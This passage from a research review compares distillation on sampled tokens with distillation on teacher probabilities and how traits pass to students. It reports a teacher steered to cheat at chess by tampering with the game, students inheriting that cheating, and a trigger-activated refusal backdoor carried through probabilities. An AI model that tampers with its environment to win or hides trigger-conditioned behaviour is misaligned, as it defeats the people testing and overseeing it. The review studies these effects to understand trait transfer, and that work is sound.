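| Training signal on the filtered text | *car* | *train* | *bear* |
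|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Teacher's probabilities with *bear* removed | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |

When a student is trained on samples, filtering the text also filters its training targets. A student trained on probabilities still learns that *bear* is a likely continuation, even if every text it sees continues with *car* or *train*. Developers have to filter the probabilities as well to keep the student from learning this directly.

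In the random-network experiment, Dubiński and colleagues removed digits, number words and words such as "minus" from the teacher's probabilities. Their two students, one trained on sampled tokens and the other on probabilities, therefore had nearly the same average target, apart from the limit of 32 tokens and any effect of the filter on earlier words. The student trained on probabilities had no direct access to the teacher's numerical answers, so its advantage most likely came from its less noisy targets.

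Removing the obvious tokens does not stop indirect transfer. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by tampering with the game. The teacher wrote 100,000 number sequences, and students learned its probabilities for only the 29 tokens that occur in such sequences. Three students then cheated, or tried to, in 58.3% of games on average. The original model did so in 10.9%, and students of teachers without the cheating vector did so in at most 7.3%. The French-answer students trained on probabilities were also limited to 29 tokens.

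The digit classifiers that learned only from spare outputs are a more extreme case. Kitkana and Arora also tested a countermeasure called liminal training on them. It weakened the alignment between copying the teacher and learning the trait, but the students still acquired the trait.

### Existing tendencies and new skills

The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that samples transmit existing tendencies more easily than new skills. Sampled tokens taught students an answer format and improved their letter counting, but taught them nothing measurable about a random network. The French rule falls between the two, because the model could already write French and recognize female names, but the connection between them was new. Passing on that connection took millions of samples.

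Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found a similar contrast. They trained some teachers on science questions and others to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students learned from 3,000 examples of either the teachers' number sequences or their answers to general questions. The table gives averages for four students, and the refusal rates are for a trigger made of common words.

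| Test | Before training | Numbers, samples | Numbers, probabilities | Answers, samples | Answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, accuracy | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Refusals when the trigger appears | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

Training on sampled tokens improved students' scores on both sets of science questions as much as training on probabilities did, but it taught them almost none of the refusal rule. By contrast, one student trained on probabilities refused 85.5% of the requests that contained the trigger.

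The improvements in science are less certain than the difference in refusals. Most results come from a single training run, and three percentage points on GPQA Diamond amount to about six of its 198 questions. When Mansurov and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a teacher that had not seen the questions, its GPQA score still rose by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 points when the numbers came from the trained teacher. ARC-Challenge provides better evidence, since the same student scored 56.3% with the trained teacher's numbers and 47.4% with the other teacher's.

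Mansurov and colleagues distinguish broad properties from conditional ones, rather than old from new. A broad property changes the teacher's behavior on many prompts, while a conditional one such as a backdoor changes little until its trigger appears, so ordinary text contains only a weak signal of it. They conclude that sampled outputs did not transmit the refusal rule at all in their setup. However, a weak signal could easily go unnoticed with 3,000 examples, since the French rule first appeared in a student's answers after more than a thousand times as many examples.

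The probabilities may also have taught the refusal rule directly, because the students learned the teacher's 1,000 most probable tokens at each position, and these could include the first words of a refusal even where the teacher answered normally. The prompts also mattered. One student trained on probabilities for number sequences refused 35.0% of requests when the trigger was the number 86465, but 2.0% when it was made of common words.

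Differences in training could also produce a contrast between old and new traits. The learning rate is the most serious concern. Both random-network students used a rate of 0.001, but noisy targets often need a lower one, as Morad and colleagues' analysis implies. Dubiński and colleagues report results for the sampled-token student only at that rate. That student also trained on the same text 20 times, and in experiments by Chen and colleagues, repeated training on a fixed set of samples eventually made students worse. The student might have learned some of the function with a lower rate, an earlier stop or more samples.

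Letter counting passed through samples and the random network did not, but a shortage of examples can't explain the difference. The letter-counting student had 11,000 answers and about 130 updates, while the random-network student had 260,000 texts and about 5,100 updates. However, the random-network student's learning rate was ten times higher, and most of its text was word lists instead of answers.

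In the random-network experiment, the teacher generated the text for both students, and both kinds of training minimized the forward KL. The source of the text and the direction of the KL therefore can't explain the gap between 38% and 0%.

Differences in setup could matter more in the work of Tang and colleagues, where soft and hard distillation also used different teachers and different kinds of text. They tested soft distillation on either text the students wrote or existing documents, with either forward or reverse KL. In all four combinations, every student preferred bears more than its control did. But no student learned from single tokens sampled from the teacher on the same text, so it is unclear how much of soft distillation's advantage over number sequences came from the probabilities.

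The clearest evidence for the pattern comes from the random-network experiment, where the student trained on sampled tokens learned the answer format completely but none of the function, from the same samples and with the same settings. A format is also much simpler than a function, because the same format works for every question. Letter counting suggests that simplicity is not the whole explanation. Like the function, it requires a different answer for each question, yet a student that already had some of the skill improved substantially from a few samples.
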